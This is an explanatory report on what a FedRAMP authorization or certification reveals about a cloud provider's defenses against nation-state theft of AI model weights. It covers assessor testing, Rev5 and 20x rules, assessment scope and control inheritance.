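# How much a FedRAMP authorization says about a provider's security against nation-state theft of AI model weights

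## What is a FedRAMP authorization, and what does it certify?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's program for assessing commercial cloud services before federal agencies entrust information to them. A service that completes the process holds a FedRAMP authorization and is listed on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace. Since mid-2026, this status has officially been called "FedRAMP Certification". FedRAMP was not created with AI model weights in mind, but AI companies now hold authorizations, which raises the question of how much the status reveals about a company's ability to protect those weights.

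Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. The attackers of most concern here are nation-states, meaning hacking operations that a government runs or backs, with large budgets, patience, and access to insiders or supply chains. ProPublica's investigation of FedRAMP recounts how Russian state hackers got into federal systems through software from a supplier, SolarWinds, and moved quietly through those systems for much of 2020. Unlike a thief looking for credit card numbers, who can switch to an easier company, a government that wants a particular laboratory's model can get it only by targeting that model.

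### Why the program exists and who takes part

In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, began requiring agencies to move to the cloud where feasible, according to *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). At the time, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. In December 2011 OMB created FedRAMP, with the slogan "do once, use many times", to end the duplication.

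Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022 through the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which placed it inside the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's buying. The Act covers only services that process unclassified information. In 2024, OMB director Shalanda Young replaced the program's founding memo with M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, which gives the program's purpose as raising agencies' "adoption and secure use of the commercial cloud". The program has aimed to promote both cloud adoption and security from the beginning.

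A FedRAMP authorization involves four parties. The provider offers the service and assembles the package, which contains a description of the system, the test results and a list of open weaknesses. The assessor is an accredited outside firm that the provider hires and pays to test the service. Older documents call assessors third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs, a term that FedRAMP (2026) has dropped from its official definitions. The FedRAMP office at GSA reviews the package and grants or refuses the authorization. (A separate FedRAMP Board of federal technology leaders sets requirements, and Young did not expect it to rule on individual packages.) The fourth party is the agency that wants to use the service. One of its senior officials has to decide whether to let the service run.

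The steps to authorization depend on the path. On the agency path, an agency examines the service first, signs its own approval letter and sends it to FedRAMP, which then does its review. On the program path, the provider applies directly to FedRAMP and needs no agency sponsor. The older Rev5 rules allow the agency path, but the newer 20x rules offer only the program path.

### Controls, baselines, levels and classes

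A control is one security requirement from SP 800-53, a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Some controls are technical, such as AC-07 on unsuccessful logon attempts and AU-12 on generating audit records. Others cover training and documentation, such as AT-02(02) on training staff about insider threats and AC-01, which requires an access policy and accompanying procedures. A baseline is the set of controls that a service needs at a given level. All four examples are in the Rev5 list for Class B, roughly the old Low baseline, in the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) released in June.

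The Low, Moderate and High impact levels come from the federal standard FIPS 199. An agency chooses a level by judging how much harm it would suffer if outsiders read its information, altered it or cut off access to it. Limited harm means Low, serious harm means Moderate, and "severe or catastrophic" harm means High. Under Rev5, a higher level requires more controls. The level depends on the potential harm to the agency, not on who might attack or how well equipped they would be.

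In 2026 FedRAMP stopped labeling cloud services with these levels and introduced four Certification Classes, A to D, for both Rev5 and 20x. FedRAMP reasoned that an impact level applies to an agency's own system and information, while a class describes how much assurance information the provider has agreed to provide. FedRAMP's Marketplace guide pairs Classes B, C and D with Low, Moderate and High, but FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements. In the table, a compensating control is a safeguard that substitutes for a missing one.

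| Class | Nearest old level | Uses for which FedRAMP presumes the package adequate | Recent independent assessment for first authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing, and uses with extremely low risk, such as processing public information | Optional |
| B | Low | Most Low systems; some Moderate or High ones with compensating controls | Required |
| C | Moderate | Most Low or Moderate systems; some High ones with compensating controls | Required |
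| D | High | Most systems at any level, especially with compensating controls | Required |

Class A requires much less than the other classes. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type II report (a common commercial security audit) from the past 12 months, plus answers to a short list of FedRAMP rules and seven of the security outcomes that 20x uses. Having a FedRAMP-recognized assessor check the package before applying is optional. "FedRAMP Certified" can therefore mean anything from this to a full High assessment, so the first thing to ask is which class a company holds.

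Even the class is a weak guide to security. According to FedRAMP's guidance, the classes "are not aligned to how secure a cloud service offering is". Many providers with world-class security programs will pay only for Class A or B, because the higher classes require more reporting and so cost more. The same guidance lets agencies use the class to gauge a provider's general investment in security capabilities. Both can be true if class and security are loosely correlated, but comparing two providers by class alone could easily rank the less secure one higher.

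### A finding, a decision and a judgment

People use the word "authorized" for three separate things.

The first is FedRAMP's finding about a service. The 2022 Act defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a product or service "has completed a FedRAMP authorization process". Young's memo adds that it is "not an endorsement of a product or service". In a January 2026 proposal on what to call its designations, FedRAMP wrote that its own Rev5 assessment happens at a single point in time and rests "primarily on a review of filed paperwork". The office checks that the materials are complete enough for agencies to use, and the assessor does what hands-on testing there is.

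An agency's authorization to operate, or ATO, is a senior federal official's decision to let a system operate and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation, given an agreed set of controls. This definition comes from OMB's Circular A-130, and NIST's *Approval to Operate* reproduces it. The accepted risk may be large. An official may authorize a service with serious known weaknesses because the agency needs it and the data are not very sensitive, while an official at another agency with more sensitive data may read the same package and decline. These decisions are consistent with each other and with the FedRAMP authorization.

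Nobody in the FedRAMP process formally judges whether a service is secure in the sense most outsiders have in mind, that a capable attacker would probably fail. The nearest thing is a risk threshold set by the FedRAMP director, who, according to Young, "determines acceptable risk for what can be called a FedRAMP authorization", while agency officials determine acceptable risk for their own agencies. The FedRAMP finding therefore involves some judgment about risk, but that judgment is about whether a service can enter a marketplace.

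In *What's Changing in 2026*, a guide for providers, FedRAMP complains that "far too many people both inside and outside government" mistook an authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole federal government. It adopted the new name, "certification", mainly because that is harder to confuse with an agency's authorization to operate.

FedRAMP is meant to protect federal customer data, which it defines as what an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to a service. Weights that a provider trained for itself do not fit that definition. Providers must report incidents to FedRAMP only if they affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of that data. Going by the wording alone, a theft of model weights that left every agency file untouched might not be reportable. Whether the assessment covers the machines that hold the weights depends on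 where the provider draws the boundary.

### The presumption of adequacy

Congress gave FedRAMP authorizations some legal force so that agencies couldn't simply ignore them and repeat the work. Under section 3613 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the assessment of security controls and the materials in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". An agency must also check whether an authorization exists before starting its own, and reuse the existing assessment as far as practicable.

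Congress told agencies to presume that the *assessment and materials* are adequate as a basis for a decision, not that the service is safe. Young's memo comes slightly closer to presuming the service is safe, because it describes a service's "security posture" as assessed and "presumptively adequate for use by Federal agencies". FedRAMP's descriptions of the classes go further and match each class to kinds of agency system. The statute is the narrowest of the three and is the binding one.

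Under the same provision, agencies keep their duties under FISMA, the general federal information security law, for any cloud service they use, and the head of an agency may find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package. Elsewhere in the section, Congress requires an agency that finds the package itself "wholly or substantially deficient" to put its reasons on record. Under Young's memo, either finding can overcome the presumption. The memo also limits the presumption to uses at or below the impact level of the authorization, and it applies only while the provider keeps up with continuous monitoring, which consists of the scans, reports and repeat assessments that follow an authorization.

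The presumption means an agency has to justify extra scrutiny. Under the preview text of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency must not add security requirements to an authorized service unless its head or a delegate determines there is a demonstrable need, and it must notify FedRAMP after asking a provider for additional information. Agencies can still ask ordinary questions about the package without restriction. This makes sense for a program built on reuse, but if twenty agencies use a service, they may have each examined it independently, or nineteen may have relied on one agency's examination.

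These sections of the Act, including the presumption, will lapse on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment, unless Congress renews them.

### The dispute over FedRAMP's job

A FedRAMP authorization is stronger evidence of security if the office reviews providers thoroughly before granting it, and the government has given two different accounts of how thorough that review is.

Young's 2024 memo is more ambitious. It calls for "an expert program" that examines providers' security claims and confirms whether they are true. It says FedRAMP should be able to conduct rigorous reviews and make providers quickly mitigate weaknesses in their architecture. FedRAMP should also consistently check complex designs and encryption schemes, and its assessments may include expert "red team" exercises, in which specialists play the attacker.

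GSA gave the other account to ProPublica in 2026, saying the program's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to ensure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 memo, objected that FedRAMP's job is to protect the public when it shares data with cloud companies, and that nobody will expect the office to call itself "a paper-pusher" after a security failure. ProPublica asked because FedRAMP had authorized GCC High, a Microsoft product, even though its own reviewers had no confidence in assessing the product's overall security.

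A reasonable argument for GSA's position is that a service's risk depends on what the agency puts in it, how the agency configures it and what else it connects to, and a central office can't know any of that. Mill would presumably reply that some questions, such as whether the provider encrypts data where it claims to, have the same answer for every customer, so it makes sense for the central office to settle them once. Whether a provider's defenses would stop the theft of model weights looks like one of those questions, since the answer doesn't depend on which agency uses the service. ProPublica also found that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews. If the office leaves the judgment to agencies and the agencies rely on the presumption, the decision rests on the provider's claims and on the assessor the provider pays.

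No one has formally settled the dispute. GAO still treated M-24-15 as the governing guidance in June 2026, and the "expert program" passage remains on FedRAMP's website. But ProPublica reported that the program had roughly two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while it was granting authorizations in record numbers. It is therefore safer to assume that the office did the narrower job for an authorization granted in 2026.

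### From Rev5 to 20x

FedRAMP is changing how it authorizes providers. The older type of authorization, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the NIST catalog, and FedRAMP describes it as a legacy approach based primarily on documented plans. GSA announced its replacement, 20x, in March 2025. A 20x provider shows that it achieves a set of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and is expected to keep checking them, largely by automated means. FedRAMP had granted twelve 20x pilot authorizations at the Low level by September 2025.

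FedRAMP released the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which govern both types, on June 24, 2026. They also change Rev5 a good deal, for instance by abolishing the old plans of action and milestones, the lists of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The transition runs as follows:

- **July 4, 2026:** the rules take effect. Applications under 20x opened on August 3 for Class A and on August 31 for Classes B and C, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).
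- **November 2026:** the AI company Perplexity becomes the first to complete the full 20x process at Class C, as reported by Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.
- **January 1, 2027:** enforcement begins. For the core certification rules, services that already hold an authorization have a grace period until their first independent assessment started after that date.
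- **June 11, 2027:** FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 authorizations.
- **December 31, 2028:** existing Rev5 authorizations stay active until at least this date, unless FedRAMP receives other instructions.

FedRAMP's online changelog (2026) shows no revision of these dates through November 16, 2026. The 20x path does not yet offer Class D, the highest class and the successor to High. FedRAMP proposed requirements for a 20x Class D pilot only in October 2026, and FedScoop reported that the pilot would start in the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027, so by the end of March 2027. Until Class D opens under 20x, a provider that wants it has to use Rev5 and find an agency sponsor.

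## What do third-party assessors test?

Most current FedRAMP authorizations are based on a Rev5 assessment, in which an outside firm checks a service against the controls in its baseline and then tries to break in. The 2026 rules change how assessors do this, but FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) does not require Rev5 providers to adopt the new method before January 2027, so a company that holds a Rev5 authorization today probably earned it under the older method.

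### Planning a Rev5 assessment

Under the old Rev5 rules, the assessor first writes a security assessment plan that sets the controls to test, the methods, the schedule and the limits on the penetration test. For a first authorization, the assessor must cover every control in the baseline, according to FedRAMP's (2024) template for the final report. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 410 controls for High, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. Under Tailored, a lighter version of Low for low-risk software services, the assessor tests only 66 controls and the provider attests to the other 90.

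The number of controls is a poor measure of protection, because a control that requires a written policy counts the same as one that requires multifactor authentication. But some of the controls that High adds are relevant to file theft. FedRAMP lists the Rev5 controls that assessors must recheck every year. Unlike the list for Class C, the list for Class D, the successor to High, includes extra monitoring of privileged users, isolation of system components and handling of insider incidents.

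### Documents, interviews and tests

SP 800-53A, the companion to NIST's control catalog, gives assessors three methods. They can examine policies, design documents, configuration settings and logs, interview the people who run the system, and test a mechanism by operating it and comparing what it does with what it should do. For each control, NIST lists suitable documents to examine, people to interview and mechanisms to test.

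FedRAMP's *300-0*, a training course for assessors, describes the work as "observation, interviews, and/or manual testing", so an assessor need not use all three methods on every control. For a control such as AC-01, on access policy, there is little to do except read the policy and ask whether people follow it. The evidence that a provider passed 323 controls therefore varies in strength, from a document the assessor read to a safeguard the assessor tried to defeat.

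Assessors also rarely look at every machine. The 2026 rules, for both Rev5 and 20x, let providers use representative samples as long as they document and explain them. Sampling finds widespread failures more reliably than isolated ones. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 servers and an assessor checks 50 at random. If 100 servers have a bad setting, the assessor will almost certainly see at least one. If only one server has it, the chance is 5%. Sampling is a sensible way to check whether a company generally does what it claims, but an intruder may need only one misconfigured server.

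Vulnerability scans are much broader. Under the Rev5 wording that FedRAMP quotes for control RA-5, the assessor scans operating systems and infrastructure, web applications, and databases once a year. The scanner logs in to each machine, lists the software and settings, and compares them with a database of known problems. FedRAMP requires the assessor to enter each result separately in a table of open risks, and to record any scan run without logging in as a finding. Scanning this thoroughly makes an old unpatched server hard to hide. But a scanner detects only flaws, or types of flaw, that somebody has already described. The results would not reveal an attacker who holds an undisclosed flaw in the same software.

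### The penetration test

In a penetration test, people try to break into a system with the owner's permission. The Rev5 rules (FedRAMP, 2022) require the test to cover six attack vectors, which are prescribed starting points and targets. In the table, a "tenant" is one customer's space within the service.

| Attack vector | What the testers attempt | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| External to corporate | Phish system administrators and managers who may influence them | Mail filters must let the messages through |
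| External to target system | Break in from the public internet | Testers know all external endpoints and bypass firewalls that would block them |
| Tenant to management system | Reach the provider's own administrative systems from a customer account | Testers get the highest customer privileges, on the production system |
| Tenant to tenant | Use one customer's account to compromise another's | Testers get two full customer accounts |
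| Mobile application | Attack the service as a user of its phone app | Out of scope if there is no app |
| Client-side software | Attack through programs that customers install | Required only for programs that customers need in order to use the service |

Some of these conditions make the test harder for the provider than a real attack would be. FedRAMP's testers start with a list of endpoints and a way around the application firewall, neither of which a foreign hacker would be given. The rule about production systems is also good because, as FedRAMP points out, development copies are rarely identical to what customers use. If testers with those advantages fail to get from a customer account to the management systems, that is some evidence that the route is well defended. For a company that sells access to a model through the cloud, that route could lead toward the weights.

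FedRAMP wants the phishing exercise to test only the staff, not the email filters, so the provider must deliver the messages unflagged and unaltered. A typical message addresses the employee by name and links to a fake login page. Anyone who submits anything on that page, even false information, fails. The employee immediately sees a notice that the email was a test, with advice on how to spot the next one. The assessor reports numbers and job roles but not names, and destroys any captured passwords. In another version of the exercise, testers check whether an employee can run an untrusted script that sends the username and the computer's name back to the assessor.

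The phishing exercise stops too early to assess the risk of weight theft. The rules don't require testers to log in with a captured password or to move from a compromised laptop toward the production system. Any large company should expect a patient attacker to fool someone eventually, so how far the attacker can get afterwards matters more than how many people clicked.

Before testing, the provider and the assessor agree which of the system's components are in scope, and the assessor drafts rules of engagement from parameters that the provider supplies. The agency official who decides whether to use the service must approve the rules before testing starts. The test plan has to give start and end dates, but FedRAMP sets no minimum length for the test. A provider that refuses an attack vector has to justify the refusal, and the assessor may record it as a high risk. But FedRAMP also encourages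 providers to report proposed tests that "seem too severe" for the service.

Testers face limits that a government attacker would ignore. They may not touch a third party's equipment without permission. They may skip a lower layer, such as a rented cloud platform, if it has its own FedRAMP authorization. They also may not exploit the provider's relationships with suppliers, customers or partners, on the theory that the ordinary controls already test those relationships. They therefore can't simulate an attack like the SolarWinds intrusion. An assessor would instead check supply-chain controls, mostly by reading documents and asking questions.

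FedRAMP covers insiders slightly better. Its threat models include a malicious employee and foreign adversaries who move through connected networks into the American service, and it urges assessors to consider each kind of insider and work out how to test for it. But none of the six mandatory attack vectors requires testers to use an ordinary engineer's account and see what they could copy. An assessor could add that test, and for a company guarding model weights it would probably be more informative than the mandatory test of the mobile application.

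It is unclear how much of the 2022 guidance will be mandatory for tests from 2027 onward. Penetration testing remains a Rev5 control, but the new ruleset on independent assessment does not repeat the six attack vectors. FedRAMP also now tells assessors to enforce only requirements published on its website.

### The red-team exercise

Rev5 added a separate red-team exercise, control CA-8(2). A penetration test usually looks for as many exploitable weaknesses as possible, and the defenders usually know about it. A red team picks an objective, such as a particular file, and tries to reach it the way a real adversary would, which also tests whether the defenders notice. ExecutiveGov reported that FedRAMP's 2024 draft testing guidance covered red-team exercises for all Moderate and High services. The 2026 rules keep the control on the yearly list for Classes C and D and omit it for Class B.

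The red-team exercise is potentially the most relevant part of a Rev5 package for model weights, because a red team can take on the objective of copying the weights without being caught. Its relevance in practice depends on how the exercise is designed. Under NIST's wording, an organization must simulate adversaries' attempts to compromise its systems under agreed rules of engagement, but it defines the exercises itself. NIST sets no minimum for the attackers' skill, time or secrecy. FedRAMP's 2022 penetration-test guidance doesn't fill these gaps because it predates the requirement.

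A provider can hire an assessor for the red-team exercise, or run it internally and have the assessor attest to its test plan, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024), an article by the assessment firm Schellman. The security staff of a large AI company may well be better hackers than the assessor's, and they know where the weights are. But a company that wants an easy pass can design an easy exercise, and the control would show as satisfied in both cases. Anyone who can obtain the red-team report should check what the team was trying to reach and how long it had.

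### The final report

At the end of an old-style Rev5 assessment, the assessor writes a security assessment report and attaches the test results, scan output and penetration-test report. A control fails if any part of it fails. The assessor rates each remaining problem High, Moderate or Low, and the provider must fix all High risks before the assessor can recommend a first authorization.

An assessor can ask to downgrade a High risk to Moderate if other safeguards reduce it, and Moderate and Low risks can stay open. The provider also fixes problems during the assessment, so the report is likely to go through several drafts, according to FedRAMP. Finding and fixing problems is much of the purpose of the assessment, but it means that a clean final report may describe a company that had few problems or one that had many and fixed those the assessor found. The report template has a tab for risks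 corrected during testing, and a reader would learn more from it about how well the company runs its security than from the recommendation.

FedRAMP's template for the report has a section headed "Consideration of Threats". The section is two sentences about the government's move to zero-trust architecture (a design approach that treats every user and device as a possible threat) and doesn't name any attacker.

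### One control, from wording to evidence

SC-28, protection of information at rest, is the control that most obviously applies to a secret file. NIST's text requires an organization to protect the confidentiality, the integrity or both of stored information, and leaves a blank for naming that information. An enhancement, SC-28(1), requires encryption to prevent unauthorized disclosure and modification, and has blanks for the information and for the components or media that hold it.

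To assess SC-28, the control for protecting information at rest, the assessor reviews the system design, the list of information that needs protection, and the storage encryption settings. The assessor also asks administrators and developers how the system manages its keys. To test the encryption, the assessor might query the cloud platform for unencrypted disks or try to read a stored file without the key. The quality of the encryption also matters to FedRAMP, whose proposed training syllabus for assessors lists SC-28 among the controls that relate to encryption validated under FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules.

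The 2026 rules require more than many assessors used to do. An assessor has to verify that the provider built what it documented and then validate that it works. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the assessor verifies that the blocking rules are in place and then validates that traffic is actually being blocked. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots.

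Passing SC-28 means that, at the time of the test, the storage the assessor examined was encrypted by an approved method for the kinds of information on the provider's list. This protects against someone who steals a disk or copies the raw storage without the keys.

SC-28, the control on protecting stored data, does little against an intruder who takes over an account or server that is allowed to decrypt the weights. A company can't run a model without decrypting its weights somewhere, and from then on protection depends on how many people and programs can reach the decrypted copy. Another control, AC-6 on least privilege, limits access to what people need for their assigned tasks, but the company assigns those tasks. If it decides that 400 researchers need to load the full weights, an assessor can confirm that other employees cannot, and the company passes AC-6. Fixed download limits, or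 a rule that two people must approve any copy, would do more to prevent theft, but a provider can pass both SC-28 and AC-6 without them.

The blanks in the controls matter more now that providers can fill in most of them. FedRAMP used to set most of these values itself, for example by requiring an action at least every 30 days. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that the program was removing the vast majority of them and letting providers set their own. Its main complaint was that almost no provider tried to exceed the minimum, even when its commercial service already did better. If that is right, a pass under the old rules shows that a company met the minimum, but almost nothing about whether it went further. Under the new rules, a strong company can record what it really does, but a weak one can choose a looser value.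 Two companies with the same pass may therefore have promised quite different things, and a reader has to look up their values to compare them.

### How 20x assessments work

A 20x assessment starts from outcomes. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) currently lists 46 of them, in ten groups such as identity management, logging and recovery planning. The one closest to SC-28 reads "Information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification." Another requires the provider to ensure that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". FedRAMP maps nearly every indicator to related NIST controls (more than 50 for the access indicator), so 20x overlaps heavily with Rev5 in subject matter but requires different proof.

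The provider has to keep checking that it achieves each indicator, mostly with software. FedRAMP calls this persistent validation. For encryption, a script might check every storage volume and alert an engineer if any is unencrypted. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, which set the rules for the 20x pilot until the 2026 rules replaced them, required providers to complete automated checks at least every seven days, or every three days under the stricter version. Providers had to review anything software could not check, such as a training program, at least every three months. If a check found a problem or stopped working, the provider had to treat that as a vulnerability.

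The assessor's main job is to judge the provider's checks. Under the pilot rules, assessors had to decide whether the automated and human checks were effective, complete and trustworthy, whether they covered all the listed systems, and whether they consistently produced the outcome the provider had documented. Assessors could not rely on screenshots or configuration dumps, except to judge the process that generated them. The 2026 rules still emphasize live evidence and require an assessor to cover every indicator each year for Classes B, C and D.

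Under the 2026 rules, assessors also no longer give an overall recommendation when a provider applies directly to FedRAMP. The assessor summarizes what it found for each requirement, the provider puts the summaries in its package, and FedRAMP decides. The assessor no longer writes a separate plan or report, though an agency that sponsors a Rev5 service can still ask for these documents. The new method also requires assessors to check every applicable FedRAMP rule in addition to the controls or indicators. FedRAMP acknowledges that this adds hundreds of items but expects most of them to be quick.

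Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors must establish whether a provider is "actually doing what they think they are doing" and getting the results it intends. This is a good test of the provider's competence and honesty, but a weaker test of whether its security goals are ambitious enough. A provider that aims to keep criminals out of customer data could pass with excellent automation without ever having planned for an intelligence service that wants its weights.

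### What each path can find

Suppose an engineer at a cloud company accidentally switches off encryption on a storage volume two months after the annual assessment. A 20x provider with a working check should find the mistake within days. A Rev5 assessor would have seen the setting when it was still correct, so finding the mistake would depend on the provider's own monitoring. 20x looks clearly better for catching mistakes like this, which are common and exploited by attackers.

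Suppose the company wrote its own login service and left a subtle flaw that lets one customer act as an administrator. No automated check will look for the flaw, because nobody knows it exists. A Rev5 penetration tester, with a privileged customer account and instructions to reach the management systems, has a fair chance of finding it. Under 20x, it is less clear that anyone would look for it. FedRAMP maps none of the 46 indicators to CA-8, the penetration-testing control. Synack, which sells penetration tests, maintains that they are not optional under either path, but its own comparison of testing schedules lists the annual penetration test only under Rev5. A 20x provider may well run penetration tests as part of its search for vulnerabilities, and a sensible assessor may ask to see the results, but the indicators do not require the tests.

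Neither path requires an open-ended search by skilled people for unknown flaws in the provider's code and infrastructure. Rev5 comes closest with the penetration test and the red-team exercise, both of which have an agreed scope and limited time. At Classes C and D, it also includes a yearly check on static code analysis, in which software scans source code for dangerous patterns and can turn up flaws that nobody has reported. The closest equivalent in 20x is an indicator on the provider's vulnerability disclosure program, through which outside researchers can report flaws. The assessor looks at how well that program works but does not have to search for flaws.

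When an assessor finds nothing serious, that is good evidence that the provider has no glaring weaknesses of the kinds the assessor looked for. It is much weaker evidence that there is nothing for a well-funded government to find, because such an attacker can keep searching for months and has to succeed only once.

### Who the assessors are

Assessors need accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). A2LA judges them against a FedRAMP supplement called R311 and against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard that covers the impartiality of staff and the consistency of procedures at many kinds of inspection firms, not just cybersecurity ones. A firm must spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity program before FedRAMP will consider it. A2LA then makes a recommendation, and FedRAMP decides whether to accept the firm.

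To keep its status, a firm needs a favorable A2LA review every year and a full reassessment every two years. FedRAMP (2026) carried over these rules with few changes. The main addition is that a firm must complete at least two FedRAMP assessments every two years. Each assessment team has at least three people: a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester.

FedRAMP tests technical skill directly through an exercise at the Baltimore Cyber Range, a training facility with simulated networks. Only senior and junior assessors had to pass it when FedRAMP proposed changes to the personnel rules after a 2024 strategy session with assessors. The proposal would have added a test for penetration testers, who do the hacking, partly because FedRAMP kept receiving assessments with inaccurate or incomplete testing.

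The proposed test has a multiple-choice part and a practical part, in which candidates work through a small network of Windows and Linux machines and a router. They use Kali Linux and Metasploit, free toolkits that most beginners learn, and must match the problems they find to five NIST controls. Under the same proposal, penetration testers would also need two years' experience and any one of 21 listed certifications. The list includes certifications that require candidates to break into machines under exam conditions, such as the OffSec Certified Professional, and written exams on general security knowledge, such as the CISSP.

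These are reasonable requirements for someone who has to find common weaknesses reliably across hundreds of cloud services. They are minimums, and some assessment firms employ people who far exceed them. But neither the exam nor the listed certifications measure whether a tester can find a new flaw in unfamiliar software or stay hidden in a network for months, the skills that distinguish the best state hacking teams.

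## What does a provider's authorization cover, and which controls does a customer inherit?

Assessors test only the systems inside an agreed scope, so even a thorough assessment reveals almost nothing about a server outside it. The authorization covers a "cloud service offering", which FedRAMP defines as "a specific, packaged cloud computing product or service". A company with five products may hold an authorization for only one of them. It may also run an authorized government edition of a product alongside a commercial edition that no FedRAMP assessor has examined. Calling the company itself "FedRAMP authorized" does not identify which products or editions are authorized.

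An authorization may also leave out parts of a product. A large cloud platform has many services, such as virtual machines, databases and key storage, and the provider has to list the ones the authorization covers. Since November 2026, the product pages on FedRAMP's Marketplace have shown a description and availability date for each certified service. Another tab lists the third-party resources a product relies on, whether each is certified, and how the product uses it.

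### How a provider sets the scope

Under the old Rev5 approach, a provider drew an authorization boundary around its system. Federal policy defines this boundary as all the components that an official authorizes, excluding connected systems with their own authorization. FedRAMP (2025) proposed dropping the term because an agency's boundary for a cloud service always includes extra parts on the agency's side. Schellman, an assessment firm, says FedRAMP never finalized its draft boundary guidance because stakeholders couldn't agree on how much protection different types of data needed. Two Rev5 providers with similar systems may therefore have drawn quite different boundaries.

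The replacement, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), applies to both Rev5 and 20x. A provider must include every information resource that is "likely to handle federal customer data" or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Information resources include employees, policies and code as well as machines, and handling includes any action, from storing data to displaying it. "Likely" is defined loosely, as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context".

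The provider determines the scope and documents it in the package. Schellman reads the rule the same way, and adds that FedRAMP doesn't want providers to spend time hardening services that neither touch federal data nor could affect it. A provider may describe other systems in a supplement, but it must clearly mark them as separate, and FedRAMP does not certify them. A company apparently could not get a FedRAMP authorization for a training cluster with no connection to federal data.

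Under the general timetable of the 2026 rules, new Rev5 authorizations don't have to use the scope rule until January 2027. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) let Rev5 providers switch early, from January 12, 2026, if an assessor reviewed the change. A company's current Rev5 authorization could therefore use either the old or the new scope approach, and customers may want to ask which.

### Do the weights fall within the scope?

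The scope rule doesn't mention model weights, so whether it covers them depends on its definitions. Suppose an AI company sells agencies access to a chatbot. The prompts and documents that agency staff supply are federal customer data. The servers that run the model handle this data, so they are in scope, along with the copy of the weights loaded on them. Tampering with that copy could corrupt the model's answers, so the weights themselves also seem to meet the test of being likely to affect federal data.

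This makes the copy of the weights that serves agencies part of the assessed system, but FedRAMP is still meant to protect the agency's data, and a thief could copy the weights without touching that data. Most controls protect both, because keeping intruders off a server protects everything on it. But a few controls that would be especially useful against weight theft do much less for agency data. One example is a strict cap on how much data can leave the server. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a typical prompt is a few kilobytes, so a cap would make stealing the weights much slower but would barely slow the theft of prompts. A provider thinking only about federal customer data therefore has little reason to install one.

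Weights can come closer to being federal customer data if the company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on an agency's records. The new weights may retain some of those records, so stealing the weights could expose the agency's data. But this applies only to the version made for that agency.

The company will also have copies of the weights elsewhere, such as on the training cluster, in backup storage, on the machines researchers use for experiments and on the servers behind its commercial product. None of these needs to handle federal customer data. The training cluster arguably affects that data indirectly, since an attacker who tampered with a model in training might later corrupt the government product. The provider initially judges whether such an effect is "likely". A sensible provider would include the system that copies finished weights into the government service, but it could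 probably leave out the research systems that come before it and still comply with the rule.

### How inheritance works

Many cloud services run on somebody else's cloud. A company that rents its servers can't inspect the locks at the data center, and FedRAMP doesn't expect it to. The company can instead inherit the relevant controls from its host, meaning that it relies on the host to carry them out and on the host's assessment as proof. In its Rev5 template for High systems, FedRAMP (2023) sets out how this works:

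1. The host goes through its own assessment. Its assessor tests the host's controls and validates that customers really can inherit the ones the host offers.
2. The host documents which controls customers can inherit in full, which they share with the host, and which they must carry out alone.
3. The tenant (the company building on the host) writes its own security plan. For an inherited control, a software provider on an authorized infrastructure cloud ticks a box and simply writes "Inherited".
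4. The tenant's assessor tests the tenant's part of the shared controls and the controls that belong to the tenant alone. FedRAMP's reviewers decide whether the set of inherited controls is appropriate.
5. An agency that uses the tenant's service can then inherit controls from the tenant in the same way.

A tenant can inherit controls only from services with a FedRAMP authorization. If the host lacks one, the tenant is fully responsible for the control even when the host carries it out. A tenant also cannot fully inherit controls that require policies and procedures, such as AC-1 on access policy. The host is not required to have anyone test how its customers carry out their share of the controls.

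Procore's *Shared Responsibility Model* describes a real chain of this kind. Procore sells construction-management software, and its government edition inherits infrastructure controls from AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government workloads. Procore runs the software, while its customers decide who gets access, set up multifactor authentication through their own login systems, and audit their user accounts. An agency that uses this service relies on at least three organizations, and a failure at any one of them is enough to let an attacker in.

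The 20x path relies on inheritance even more. According to *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a September 2026 proposal from FedRAMP, FedRAMP designed 20x exclusively for services hosted on infrastructure or platforms that already had a Rev5 authorization. A 20x authorization will therefore usually rely on another provider's Rev5 assessment for physical security. An AI company that serves its models mainly from its own data centers will have to wait for the rules FedRAMP plans for 2027, or use Rev5 before it closes to new applicants.

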